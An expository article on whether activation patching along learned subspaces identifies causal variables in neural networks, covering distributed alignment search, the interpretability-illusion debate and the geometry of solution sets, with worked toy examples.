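# Does Patching a Subspace Identify a Causal Variable? Theory and Experiments on Activation Patching

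## What a subspace patch is and what it would take to identify a variable

Activation patching is a method for studying how a trained neural network arrives at its output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of its internal values from one run into the other, and observes how the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithm a network carries out from its weights and internal states. The older form of the method copies everything at one internal location, whereas subspace patching copies only the part of the internal state that lies along certain directions, usually chosen by an optimisation procedure. Even if the output changes as predicted, that result alone does not show that those directions encode a particular variable, such as the order in which two names appeared in a sentence. Researchers disagree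 about how much more evidence is needed.

Many of the experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token's position, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model and the standard one for such experiments, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. Its residual stream has 768 numbers per position, and each MLP's hidden layer has 3,072. An activation is the vector at one of these locations for a given input.

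### Copying a whole activation

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain basic activation patching with two landmarks. The researcher first runs the model on the source input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activation at some location in the model. The researcher then runs the model on the base input, "The Colosseum is in", replaces the activation at the same location with the stored one, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that location in the model matters for recalling where landmarks are.

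This is whole-state patching. Because it involves no training, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses it as the reference for judging trained patches. It is also unselective. The activation at one position may hold the landmark, the language of the text and the grammar of the sentence, and the patch transfers them all together.

The reasoning behind the procedure comes from causal mediation analysis, which isolates the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable (the indirect effect). Jesse Vig and colleagues brought it to language models in 2020, in a study of gender bias that treated the model's internal components as the intermediate variables. In the same year, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts used the same operation under the name "interchange intervention". Their line of work aimed to check whether a network carries out a particular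 algorithm that the researcher has written down. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) covers both uses with one theory, which gives the conditions under which a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated one.

### Copying part of an activation

Write **b** for the base activation and **s** for the source activation. A subspace patch replaces **b** by

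**b** + PPᵀ(**s** − **b**),

where P is a matrix with orthonormal columns: each has length one, and any two are at right angles. The columns span the chosen subspace. Pᵀ(**s** − **b**) measures how far the two activations differ along each column, and the second multiplication turns those measurements back into a vector in the original space. The result agrees with the source inside the subspace and with the base in every direction at right angles to it. With a single column **d**, the patch just adds a multiple of **d** to the base activation. With as many columns as the activation has entries, PPᵀ is the identity matrix and the patch is whole-state patching again.

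*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Its network has two hidden units and computes the logical AND of two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1. The weights rotate the input by 20 degrees. The output score is the sum of the two hidden units minus 1.8, and a positive score means "true".

| Input (p, q) | Hidden activation | Score | Answer |
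|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −1.80 | false |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | −0.52 | false |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |

In this example, the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and the aim is to carry over only the value of p. A change in p moves the activation along **d** = (0.94, 0.34). The source activation differs from the base activation by (1.28, −0.60), and the component of that difference along **d** is 0.94 × 1.28 − 0.34 × 0.60 = 1.00. Adding 1.00 × **d** to the base activation gives (0.60, 1.28), the activation the network computes on (1, 1). The score is 0.08, so the answer is "true", although the unpatched network answers "false" on both the base and the source. Whole-state patching would also have given "false", because it copies q = 0 as well as p = 1.

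Suppose we patch only the first hidden unit, so that **d** = (1, 0). With the same pair, the activation becomes (0.94, 0.94) and the score is again 0.08, so the patch works equally well on this pair. But if we change the source to (1, 1), which has the same value of p as the previous source, the activation becomes (0.60, 0.94) and the score becomes −0.26. The answer is then "false", whereas a clean transfer of p would give "true". This is the only failure among the sixteen possible pairs of base and source, so a researcher who tried a handful of pairs could easily miss it.

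### High-level models and distributed alignment search

We can call that last patch a failure only if we know what the output should have been. The two runs do not determine this, but a high-level causal model does. Such a model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule (a mechanism) by which each variable depends on others. Intervening on the model means overriding one of these rules with a chosen value. For the AND network, the model can have one variable that copies p, another that copies q, and an output that is true when both are true. The predicted result of a patch is the model's output when the copy of p takes its source value and the copy of q keeps its base value.

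High-level models are useful when several of them fit a network's ordinary behaviour equally well. In the hierarchical equality task, a network sees four objects, w, x, y and z, and must answer "true" if the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) both match or if neither does. One obvious algorithm computes whether w = x, computes whether y = z, and compares the results. Another stores the identity of w in a single intermediate variable and makes all the comparisons in the final step. Both give the right answer on every input, and their predictions differ only when someone changes an intermediate variable.

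Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses such predictions to train the subspace. Earlier, researchers searched by brute force through groups of neurons, assuming that each variable has its own neurons. DAS does not assume this. The researcher chooses the high-level model, the location in the network and the number of dimensions k, and freezes the network's weights. Each training example consists of a base input, a source input and a label, which is the output the high-level model gives when the variable takes its source value. DAS rotates both activations with an orthogonal matrix R, replaces the first k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, rotates the result back and lets the network finish its run. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the label, and gradient descent adjusts only R. The columns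 of P are the k directions that R maps onto the first k coordinates.

The training signal is therefore the output after a patch. It does not depend on how the same directions behave without an intervention, and much of the later dispute stems from this.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. In the AND network, the 20-degree direction has an IIA of 100% for the variable that copies p. The first hidden unit, which is the wrong answer, scores 94% (15 out of 16). On hierarchical equality, with sixteen hidden units, DAS reached 1.00 for the model with both equality variables and 0.52, about chance, for the model that stores the identity of w. Brute-force search over neurons reached at most 0.60 for the two equalities. These results are the best of three runs, measured on the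 training data, so they are better evidence of what the search can fit than of how it generalises. The contrast between the two models is still large, and ordinary accuracy could not have revealed it.

### Name position in a sentence about Mary and John

The standard test case in language models is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analysed in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A three-step algorithm suffices: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

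Part of this task seems to depend on position. Wang and colleagues found a few attention heads whose signal steers later heads away from the position where the repeated name first appeared. The variable therefore has two values: the repeated name comes either first or second in the opening clause. Suppose the base sentence begins with "Mary and John", the source sentence begins with "John and Mary", and John is repeated in both. The correct answer is "Mary" in both cases. But the signal from the source run steers the model away from the first name, which in the base sentence is Mary. A patch that transfers only name position should therefore make the model give the wrong answer, "John".

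IIA is a coarse measure of such a patch's effect, and many authors prefer the logit difference. A logit is the network's raw score for a token before it converts scores into probabilities, and the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" equals the log odds between the two names. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which is odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name. A patch that halves this difference lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. The model still answers "Mary", so IIA does not detect the change on that sentence. Makelov and colleagues argue that the logit difference is the better measure because several components often produce one signal together, and a single component can matter a great deal without being able to flip the answer by itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that IIA applies a threshold to the same quantity. IIA therefore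 also fails to detect when a patch shifts the odds further than copying the whole activation would.

### Control, use and encoding

Suppose the patch works and the model answers "John". A researcher may report that "this subspace encodes name position", but that can mean at least three things, and the experiment gives much stronger evidence about some of them than others.

The most modest claim is one of **control**, that replacing the activation's component in this subspace changes the output in the predicted way. The patch tests this directly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, class it as an interventional claim, meaning a claim about an edit's average effect on some measure of behaviour over a set of prompts. Control may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model on prompts like the tested ones.

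The further claim of **use** is that, on ordinary inputs without patching, differences along the subspace help produce the output. Control does not imply this, since a patch may work through a dormant direction, one that hardly affects the output at the values ordinary inputs produce but would affect it at others. Use does not imply control either. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output only after the experimenter knocks out the heads that normally do so. With such backups, intervening on a component the model normally uses can leave the output nearly unchanged. Joshi and colleagues make the point in terms of sufficiency. A successful patch shows that intervening here is enough to shift the behaviour, but not whether the behaviour needs this component or whether another pathway would have worked as well.

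The claim of **encoding** is that the subspace carries the intended variable and not something that merely varies with it. In the original DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, a language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Their high-level model had a variable for whether the first word entails the second, and DAS found a subspace in the ninth layer with a perfect IIA for that variable. They then trained a second rotation inside the subspace and found that it split into a representation of each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace stored the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation, rather than the relation itself. The perfect IIA from the first test did not reveal this. The same test on the hierarchical equality network gave 0.50 to 0.51, no better than chance,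 so the equality variable there did not reduce to representations of the individual objects.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in studying whether models reuse the variables behind their decisions when explaining those decisions. It separates four findings: a variable is present at a location, an attribution method assigns importance to it, disturbing it changes the output, and the network causally uses it. None of these implies the next. The paper proposes a control specific to the variable's identity, because a control that only checks whether anything changed would be too permissive.

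### What a unique answer would be

Statisticians call the missing property identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence, together with stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adapts this definition to explanations of neural networks. A task consists of a distribution of causal questions about the network, a class of admissible explanations and a measure of error. It is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the lowest expected error, apart from symmetries that one has agreed to ignore. IIA fits this scheme, with interchange interventions as the questions, alignments between a high-level model and subspaces as the explanations, and one minus IIA as the expected error.

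Evidence often rules out some hypotheses but leaves more than one. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses an equivalence class if the available interactions with the model cannot tell them apart. Something is identifiable up to an equivalence class if the evidence shows which class is correct but not which member of it is.

Some of these equivalence classes are harmless. Rotating the columns of P among themselves leaves PPᵀ unchanged, so no patch can single out axes within a subspace. Other classes depend on the metric. In the AND network, every direction between about 14 and 23 degrees has an IIA of 100%, including the 20-degree direction, because small errors in the score do not change the answer. Under IIA, these directions form one equivalence class. A stricter criterion would require the patched score to equal the score on the ordinary input that combines the source's p with the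 base's q. Only the 20-degree direction meets it.

For control, one of the three claims, a unique answer is a single value for the average change in the output when one patches a given subspace on a given distribution of inputs. The experiment measures this average, and the main source of error is sampling. Many subspaces may have the same effect, but a claim of control does not require that only one does.

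Identifying what the network uses means finding the one subspace through which the differences that ordinary inputs produce at this location reach the output, or a class of subspaces that agree on every ordinary run. The output after a patch is not enough to do this without further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three that users of activation patching commonly leave unstated: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not switch on dormant parallel circuits, and that the behavioural measure reflects the causal property of interest. Without the second assumption, a patch can succeed even if the network never uses the patched subspace.

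The variable a subspace encodes is uniquely identified, up to a relabelling of its values, if every rival variable implies a different result for at least one of the interventions the researcher has carried out. If name position and some rival change together in every pair of base and source, they belong to one equivalence class, and more pairs of the same kind will not separate them. The choice of pairs therefore determines which variables the experiment can distinguish. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on a mixture in which half the pairs share their two names and half have four different names. A subspace that carried only the identity of the first name might well pass on pairs that share names, but it has no obvious way to pass when the source's first name does not occur in the base sentence.

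A high IIA for one hypothesis does not rule out its rivals because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, an incompatible hypothesis may also have a high IIA. The paper recommends reporting the whole equivalence class when the evidence does not single out a member. This is not yet common practice. Lin and Liu, whose slogan is "Validation is not identification", examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. A wider check of thirty papers by two coders had the same result, but the coders worked from titles and abstracts, which would not be expected to contain such a section. The ten papers were hand-picked, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole, though they include some of its best-known papers, such as the original IOI study.

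## A three-unit network in which many directions work

In a linear network with three hidden units, a patch can succeed along more than one direction. Makelov and colleagues built this network to isolate the effect they call an interpretability illusion. The input is a single number x. The hidden activation is **h** = x(1, 0, 1), so the first and third units both hold x and the second holds 0. The output is the dot product of **h** with the readout vector (0, 2, 1), which is 2h₂ + h₃. This equals x, so the network copies its input. The high-level model needs only one variable, the value of x. A patch that transfers this variable from a source input x′ to a base input x should make the network output x′.

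### Two patches with the same result

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5) respectively. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5, as it should be. The third unit seems the natural place to find the variable because it holds x and has a non-zero weight in the readout.

We can instead patch along **m** = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which weights the first two units equally and excludes the third. The activations differ by (4, 0, 4), which has component 4/√2 along **m**. Adding 4/√2 times **m** to the base activation gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as before, although the third unit still has its base value. For any pair of inputs, the patched activation is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is x′.

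Neither of the two units in the mixture could have done this alone. Makelov and colleagues describe the first unit as causally disconnected and the second as dormant, and they define both terms for any subspace U of a component's activation:

- U is **causally disconnected** if, on every input, replacing the activation's projection onto U with any other vector in U leaves the output unchanged.
- U is **dormant** if replacing the projection with its value on another input from the same distribution almost always leaves the output about the same, while some other value would change it substantially.

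The first unit is disconnected because its readout weight is zero, so changing it does not affect the output. The second unit is dormant because it is 0 on every input. Patching it alone changes nothing, but setting it to 1 by hand would raise the output by 2. Whether a direction is disconnected depends only on the downstream weights, but whether it is dormant also depends on the inputs, so a direction that is dormant on one set of prompts may be active on another.

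Only the first unit contributes to the difference measured along **m**, since the second does not vary. The patch then adds a multiple of **m**, which changes both units by the same amount. The second unit therefore receives half of the first unit's difference, and the readout weight of 2 doubles this to the full difference. An unequal mixture, (cos α, sin α, 0), would transfer a fraction cos α sin α of the difference, which is largest at 45 degrees. Makelov and colleagues prove the same for any disconnected direction paired with a perfectly dormant one, so a search for the strongest such patch should find a roughly equal mixture of the two.

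### A closed curve of solutions

The two directions are not isolated cases. Let **d** = (d₁, d₂, d₃) be any direction of length one. The source and base activations differ by (x′ − x)(1, 0, 1), and the component of this difference along **d** is (x′ − x)(d₁ + d₃). The patch adds that multiple of **d** to the base activation, and each unit of **d** changes the output by 2d₂ + d₃. The patched output is therefore

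x + (x′ − x)(2d₂ + d₃)(d₁ + d₃).

It equals x′ for every pair of inputs exactly when

(2d₂ + d₃)(d₁ + d₃) = 1.

The third unit gives 1 × 1, and **m** gives √2 × 1/√2. To find the other solutions, replace the 1 on the right by d₁² + d₂² + d₃², which has the same value for a unit vector. After multiplying out and cancelling, the condition becomes

d₃(d₁ + 2d₂) = (d₁ − d₂)².

Every term now has degree two, so the length of the vector doesn't matter. We can choose any d₁ and d₂ for which d₁ + 2d₂ is not zero, solve for d₃, and rescale the result to length one. If d₁ + 2d₂ is zero, the right-hand side must also be zero, which forces d₁ = d₂ = 0 and leaves only the third unit. So there is exactly one solution for each ratio of d₁ to d₂. As that ratio approaches −2, the solutions approach the third unit, so they form a closed curve that passes through both the third unit and **m**. Every direction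 on this curve gives the same patched outputs.

Some points on the curve, again with base 1 and source 5, are:

| Direction | Patched activation | Output, 2h₂ + h₃ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, the mixed direction | (3, 2, 1) | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction in which inputs move the activation | (5, 0, 5) | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| (0, 2, 1)/√5, the readout direction | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 3.2 + 1.8 = 5 |
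| (8, 4, 1)/9 | (4.56, 1.78, 1.44) | 3.56 + 1.44 = 5 |

If a researcher ran DAS on this network with one dimension and a squared-error loss, the loss would be zero everywhere on the curve, and the search's endpoint would depend on its starting point.

Nor does the size of the effect help. Tanyel and Ayvaz analyse the same network and find that the mixed direction has exactly the effect of whole-state patching, although the readout vector lies about 72 degrees from the direction in which inputs move the activation. Their comparison of learned patches with whole-state patches therefore does not flag it, and they note that Makelov and colleagues define the illusion by its mechanism rather than its size. (The way the number of solutions grows with the size of the activation space is a general result, which the next section takes up.)

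Knocking out a direction does not distinguish between the directions on the curve either. On an ordinary run, the part of the activation along **d** contributes (2d₂ + d₃)(d₁ + d₃)x to the output. For every direction on the curve, this equals x, the entire output, so setting that part to zero makes the output 0. Saying that the network uses a direction on ordinary inputs therefore does not identify a single direction unless one first decides which parts of the activation count as separate.

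### Leaving the line of ordinary activations

Every input puts the activation on the line where the second unit is 0 and the other two are equal. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and patching along **m** gives (3, 2, 1), and neither is on this line. Both patches therefore produce activations that no input would, so this is not a reason to prefer the third unit. Of all the directions on the curve, only (1, 0, 1)/√2 keeps the patched activation on the line, and patching along it is the same as patching the whole state.

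The two patches differ in which units depart from their ordinary pattern. After the patch to the third unit, the first and third units have different values, but the output does not depend on the first. The units it does depend on match the source run exactly. After the patch along **m**, the second unit holds 2, a value it never takes on any input. The readout gives this unit a weight of 2, so it contributes 4 to the output and makes up for the third unit, which still holds 1.

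This difference between the patches is real, but it appears only in a unit-by-unit description. Subtracting each patched activation from the source activation, (5, 0, 5), leaves (4, 0, 0) for the third unit and (2, −2, 4) for **m**. The readout maps both remainders to zero, so both patches reproduce the source run's output.

### The null-space test

Makelov and colleagues propose a test for telling such cases apart. It applies to the hidden activations of an MLP layer, which affect the rest of the model only through an output matrix. Any direction in the space of these activations is the sum of two parts. One lies in the matrix's null space, the set of vectors it maps to zero, and is therefore causally disconnected. The other lies in the matrix's row space, the set of vectors orthogonal to the null space. The researcher removes the null-space part and patches along what remains. If the effect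 disappears, the original patch relied on the causally disconnected part. If a similar effect remains, that is evidence against an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, apply this test to the three-unit network and find that the supposedly faithful third unit fails it. The group includes the developers of DAS. The row space of the readout is the line through (0, 2, 1), and the third unit splits as

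(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2),

with the null-space part first. Patching with the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) as it stands picks up 0.2 of the difference between the inputs, and the readout multiplies it by 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1. Only 20% of the effect survives. With base 1 and source 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

The arithmetic is correct, and the same calculation for **m** counts further against the test. The row-space part of **m** is (0, 0.57, 0.28), which keeps 40% of the effect, so the "illusory" direction keeps twice as much as the "faithful" one. In general, the share kept is (2d₂ + d₃)²/5, the squared cosine of the angle between **d** and the readout vector. It is only 10% for (1, 0, 1)/√2, even though patching that direction reproduces whole-state patching exactly. Scored this way, the test measures how closely a direction aligns with the readout vector, and only the readout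 direction keeps the whole effect.

However, all these figures depend on using the row-space part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe a patch along the subspace spanned by that part, which requires a unit vector because a subspace has no length. The patch uses the vector twice, once to measure the difference and once to add it back, so rescaling the vector multiplies the effect by the square of the scaling factor. The row-space part of the third unit has length 0.447, so rescaling it to length one multiplies the effect by 1/0.447² = 5 and restores it to 100%. For **m**, the length is 0.632, the factor is 2.5, and the effect again returns to 100%.

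Wu and colleagues report in a footnote that the original code rescales both parts to unit length. They state that this would make the illusory effect even larger, because both parts have length less than one. But rescaling shrinks the gap between the two patches from 80% to nothing. The footnote gives no calculation, though the reply's formula for the gap does produce a larger number. It multiplies the variation along the null-space part by the readout of the row-space part, and with the rescaled vectors this product rises from 0.8 to 2. However, the formula holds only when the two parts add up to the original direction, and after rescaling they do not.

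So Wu and colleagues are right about the unscaled patch and wrong about the scaled one. The scaled test still does not justify the labels, because both directions pass it. When the output is a single number, the row space is a line, and every direction that is not wholly disconnected has the same row-space part after rescaling. The test therefore patches along (0, 2, 1)/√5 whichever of these directions it starts from. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that patching along the readout direction of a linear network has the same effect as patching the whole state, so the scaled test here amounts to a whole-state patch.

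The outcome changes if only part of the hidden layer is the component under test. Suppose that the first two units belong to an MLP layer and the third stands for the residual connection that carries information around it. In real models, Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion in this situation. The readout from the MLP layer alone is (0, 2). Its null space is the first unit, its row space is the second, and **m** splits into the disconnected and dormant parts from which it was built. Removing the disconnected part leaves a patch to the second unit, which has no effect however the remaining vector is scaled, so the test gives the intended verdict. When the test covers all three units, the row-space part of **m** includes some of the third unit, which varies with the input, so that part is not dormant.

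The reply also raises a conceptual objection that does not depend on normalisation. A direction that faithfully represents a variable will usually have some null-space part, because nothing forces the earlier layers to write only where the later layers read. In this network, for example, inputs move the activations along (1, 0, 1), and the first unit's share of that movement has no effect on the output. A large null-space part is therefore not evidence against a direction, but it could count against the direction if the remaining part had no effect when patched at full length. The objection limits what the null-space test can show, but that result would still be evidence.

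### A rotation that exchanges the labels

Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that the distinction is artificial in this example. One can describe the same hidden layer with a different set of perpendicular axes and adjust the weights to match, so that the network computes exactly what it did before. They choose these:

- (1, 1, 0)/√2, the mixed direction **m**;
- (−1, 1, −2)/√6, which varies with the input but has a readout weight of zero;
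- (−1, 1, 1)/√3, which is constant on all inputs but has a readout weight of √3.

In the new coordinates, the hidden activation is x(0.71, −1.22, 0) and the readout vector is (1.41, 0, 1.73). The first coordinate carries x to the output, the second is disconnected, and the third is dormant. The old third unit becomes (0, −0.82, 0.58), a mixture of the disconnected and dormant axes. Anyone who first saw the network in these coordinates would call **m** the faithful direction and the old third unit the illusion.

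Linear algebra alone cannot break this tie, so Makelov and colleagues appeal to the network's components. In a transformer, the third unit corresponds to a signal that attention heads wrote to the residual stream, and the other two correspond to directions inside an MLP layer. The rotation would have to mix activations from these two places. The researchers argue that heads and MLP layers do observably different kinds of work (for example, heads move and compare information in the text, while MLP layers recall facts), so explanations that blend them will be less principled and less parsimonious. This assumption about good units of explanation is supported by earlier findings, but no patching result could establish it on its own.

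The boundary does not exclude every rival description, though. Wu and colleagues use a different rotation, which turns only the first two axes, to **m** and (−1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations along these new axes are x/√2 and −x/√2, and the readout weight on both is √2. On this reading, the network computes x − x + x, with one copy of the input along **m**, another that cancels it, and a third in the third unit. The rotation mixes only units that could belong to one MLP layer.

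Two more patches test this description. Patching **m** and the third unit together should replace two of the three terms and give 2x′ − x. With base 1 and source 5, the activation becomes (3, 2, 5) and the output is 9, as predicted, which is well above the source's own output of 5. Patching the whole plane of the first two units should have no effect, because it replaces the two terms that cancel. The activation becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. A subspace that contains a successful direction can therefore fail, because the larger patch also transfers the term that cancels that direction's effect.

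The description with one disconnected and one dormant unit predicts these same results, so they do not show that x − x + x is the network's real algorithm. The reply treats the example as a case of multiple causal abstractions, in which more than one alignment between a high-level model and the network is correct. Aligning more of the hidden layer at once can remove some of the alternatives, but according to the reply, several fully correct ones are likely to remain in complicated networks, especially when the high-level model is simple.

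### Whether to call it an illusion

Both groups accept the algebra and expect such directions to be common in the MLP layers of real models, but they disagree about what a researcher learns from finding one.

Makelov and colleagues distinguish two purposes of subspace patching, changing a model's behaviour and locating the features behind it, and conclude from these examples that success at the first does not guarantee the second. The patch can create a mediator that the model did not have. They admit that they have no definition of the true mechanistic explanation against which to call another one illusory. They also concede that an MLP layer might contain two strong signals that cancel, as in the x − x + x reading, and that researchers have seen whole attention heads partly oppose one another. But they doubt that near-perfect cancellation is widespread. Their linear algebra argument predicts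 a working direction in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if every such layer took part in the computation.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They call the phenomenon "a simple fact about the geometry of representations" and think a good method ought to be able to find it. A rule that only single units or whole components can be meaningful would exclude the distributed variables that DAS is designed to find. Patching the third unit, about as ordinary a target as there could be, also produces an activation outside the network's usual range. Wu and colleagues would regard even a confirmed case in a real language model as interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

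Tanyel and Ayvaz leave the choice of word open and suggest measuring how much of the effect appears when one patches the whole component. In this network, that again depends on where the boundary is drawn. Patching all three units gives the full effect, while patching only the first two gives none. If the component is the first two units, the result supports the claim that differences between ordinary inputs do not reach the output through the component as a whole. It is also compatible with two copies that cancel.

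Makelov and colleagues argue that directions that work when patched arise whether or not training put any structure there, which would weaken the case for "latent causal structure". They argue that the construction needs only a direction that varies with the input and another that can affect the output, and they report finding a working direction even in an MLP layer with random weights. If so, finding one in a trained layer is poor evidence that the layer learned to represent the variable, although it still shows what a patch there can do.

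## How many linear subspaces can produce a given effect

In the three-unit network, the directions that produce the given effect form a closed curve. Activation spaces in language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the corresponding sets of solutions are far larger. Tanyel and Ayvaz give the algebra for counting them. Their theory applies to any network with a smooth output, but it is approximate because it treats the output as a linear function of the activation between the base run and the source run.

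### The range of possible effects

Suppose we measure the output by a single number, such as the logit difference between the source input's answer and the base input's answer. Let **Δ** = **s** − **b** be the change in the activation from the base run to the source run, and let **w** be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. (Tanyel and Ayvaz take the gradient halfway between **b** and **s**.) Moving the activation by a vector **v** then changes the output by about the dot product **w**·**v**.

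A patch along a unit vector **d** moves the activation by (**d**·**Δ**)**d**, so its effect is approximately

(**w**·**d**)(**d**·**Δ**).

The first factor is the output's sensitivity to **d**, and the second is how far the two activations differ along **d**.

Every pair of inputs has its own **w** and **Δ**, but the patch uses the same **d** for all of them. The mean effect over pairs is **d**ᵀM**d**, where

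M = sym E[**wΔ**ᵀ].

Here E is the mean over pairs, and **wΔ**ᵀ is the matrix with entry wᵢΔⱼ in row i and column j. The operation sym averages a matrix with its transpose, which does not change **d**ᵀM**d**. Whole-state patching moves the activation by all of **Δ**, so its mean effect is E[**w**·**Δ**]. This equals the trace tr M, the sum of M's diagonal entries.

The trace is the same in every set of perpendicular axes, so the effects of patching along each axis separately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. The same is true of larger perpendicular subspaces, for which the mean effect is tr(PᵀMP). A subspace therefore has a larger effect than the whole state exactly when the rest of the space has a negative effect. As Tanyel and Ayvaz stress, such a subspace need not isolate the variable more cleanly.

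The paper's range theorem gives the limits of the effect. Across all directions **d**, **d**ᵀM**d** takes every value from the smallest eigenvalue of M to the largest, and no others. For a k-dimensional subspace, the limits are the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues and the sum of the k largest.

### A proof for one pair

For a single pair, a geometric argument gives the range. The patch moves the activation by **v** = (**d**·**Δ**)**d**, and this is at right angles to the remainder, **Δ** − **v**. By Thales' theorem, the patched activation then lies on the sphere that has **b** and **s** at opposite ends of a diameter. Every point of the sphere also corresponds to some direction. The effect **w**·**v** is proportional to height above **b**, if we take **w** to point upwards. The centre of the sphere has effect ½**w**·**Δ**. The highest and lowest points are half the length of **Δ** above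 and below it, so their effects are

½(**w**·**Δ** ± |**w**||**Δ**|).

These are two of the eigenvalues of M, and any others are zero. Their sum is **w**·**Δ**, the effect of whole-state patching. Unless **w** and **Δ** point in the same direction, |**w**||**Δ**| is larger than **w**·**Δ**, so the top of the sphere is higher than **s**. The direction from **b** to the top bisects the angle between **w** and **Δ**.

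Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this in two dimensions with **Δ** = (1, 0) and **w** = (1, 1), so the inputs differ only in the first coordinate and the output depends equally on both coordinates. The matrix M has rows (1, ½) and (½, 0), trace 1, and eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207.

| Patch | Movement of the activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (1, 0), the direction of change | (1, 0) | 1 |
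| Along (0.92, 0.38), the bisector | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Along (−0.38, 0.92), at right angles to the bisector | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

Patching the bisector has a larger effect than patching the direction in which the inputs differ, although the two are 22.5 degrees apart. It changes the second coordinate by 0.354, even though the inputs have the same second coordinate. Patching at right angles to the bisector changes that coordinate by -0.354, which is why its effect is negative.

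If **w** is instead (0, 1), the first coordinate is causally disconnected and the second is dormant. Whole-state patching has no effect, but the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and a patch along the bisector, (1, 1)/√2, changes the output by ½. Makelov and colleagues call this pattern an illusion. It is the 90-degree case of the geometry that produced an excess of 21% at 45 degrees.

### The dimension of the solution set

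On the sphere, the patches with a chosen effect τ all lie at one height. In three dimensions they form a circle, which produces the closed curve in the three-unit network. In D dimensions, the unit vectors form a surface of dimension D − 1, and the equation **d**ᵀM**d** = τ removes one dimension. If τ lies strictly inside the range of possible effects, the solutions generally form a surface of dimension D − 2. This surface has 766 dimensions for the residual stream of GPT-2 small and 3,070 for the hidden layer of one of its MLPs.

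Higher-dimensional subspaces leave even more freedom. Specifying a k-dimensional subspace takes k(D − k) numbers, so one equation leaves k(D − k) − 1 of them free. With k = 8 in GPT-2's residual stream, 6,079 numbers remain free.

The slice shrinks to a point only at the ends of the range. A search for the largest possible effect therefore has a unique answer, up to sign, if the largest eigenvalue occurs only once. But this unique direction can still be the wrong one, as in the two-dimensional example, where it is the bisector rather than the direction in which the inputs differ.

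More pairs of inputs do not necessarily help. A target for the mean effect is a single equation, however many pairs go into the mean. To narrow the set, we have to require the correct effect on each pair separately, which gives one equation per pair:

(**w**ᵢ·**d**)(**d**·**Δ**ᵢ) = **w**ᵢ·**Δ**ᵢ.

Here the target is the effect of whole-state patching on that pair. If the equations are independent, N pairs leave a solution set of D − 1 − N dimensions, but often they are not independent. If every pair changes the activation along the same direction, by differing amounts, and has the same readout direction (the gradients **w**ᵢ are multiples of one vector), then all the equations are multiples of one another. Any number of pairs then leaves D − 2 dimensions, the same as a single pair. This happens in the three-unit network.

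If the readout direction **w** is the same for all pairs but the changes vary, we can rewrite the condition as

**Δ**ᵢ·(**w** − (**w**·**d**)**d**) = 0.

Each independent change now removes a dimension. Once the changes span the whole space, the bracket must be zero, and the only solution left is the readout direction. By symmetry, if all pairs share one direction of change but have varied gradients, the solution left is the direction of change. Varied pairs can therefore lead to a unique solution, but which one depends on whether the changes or the gradients vary. A task with the same two candidate answers in every pair, patched just before the output, comes close to having a single readout direction. More varied sentences would then lead towards the direction that separates the two answers, whichever variable the researcher was looking for.

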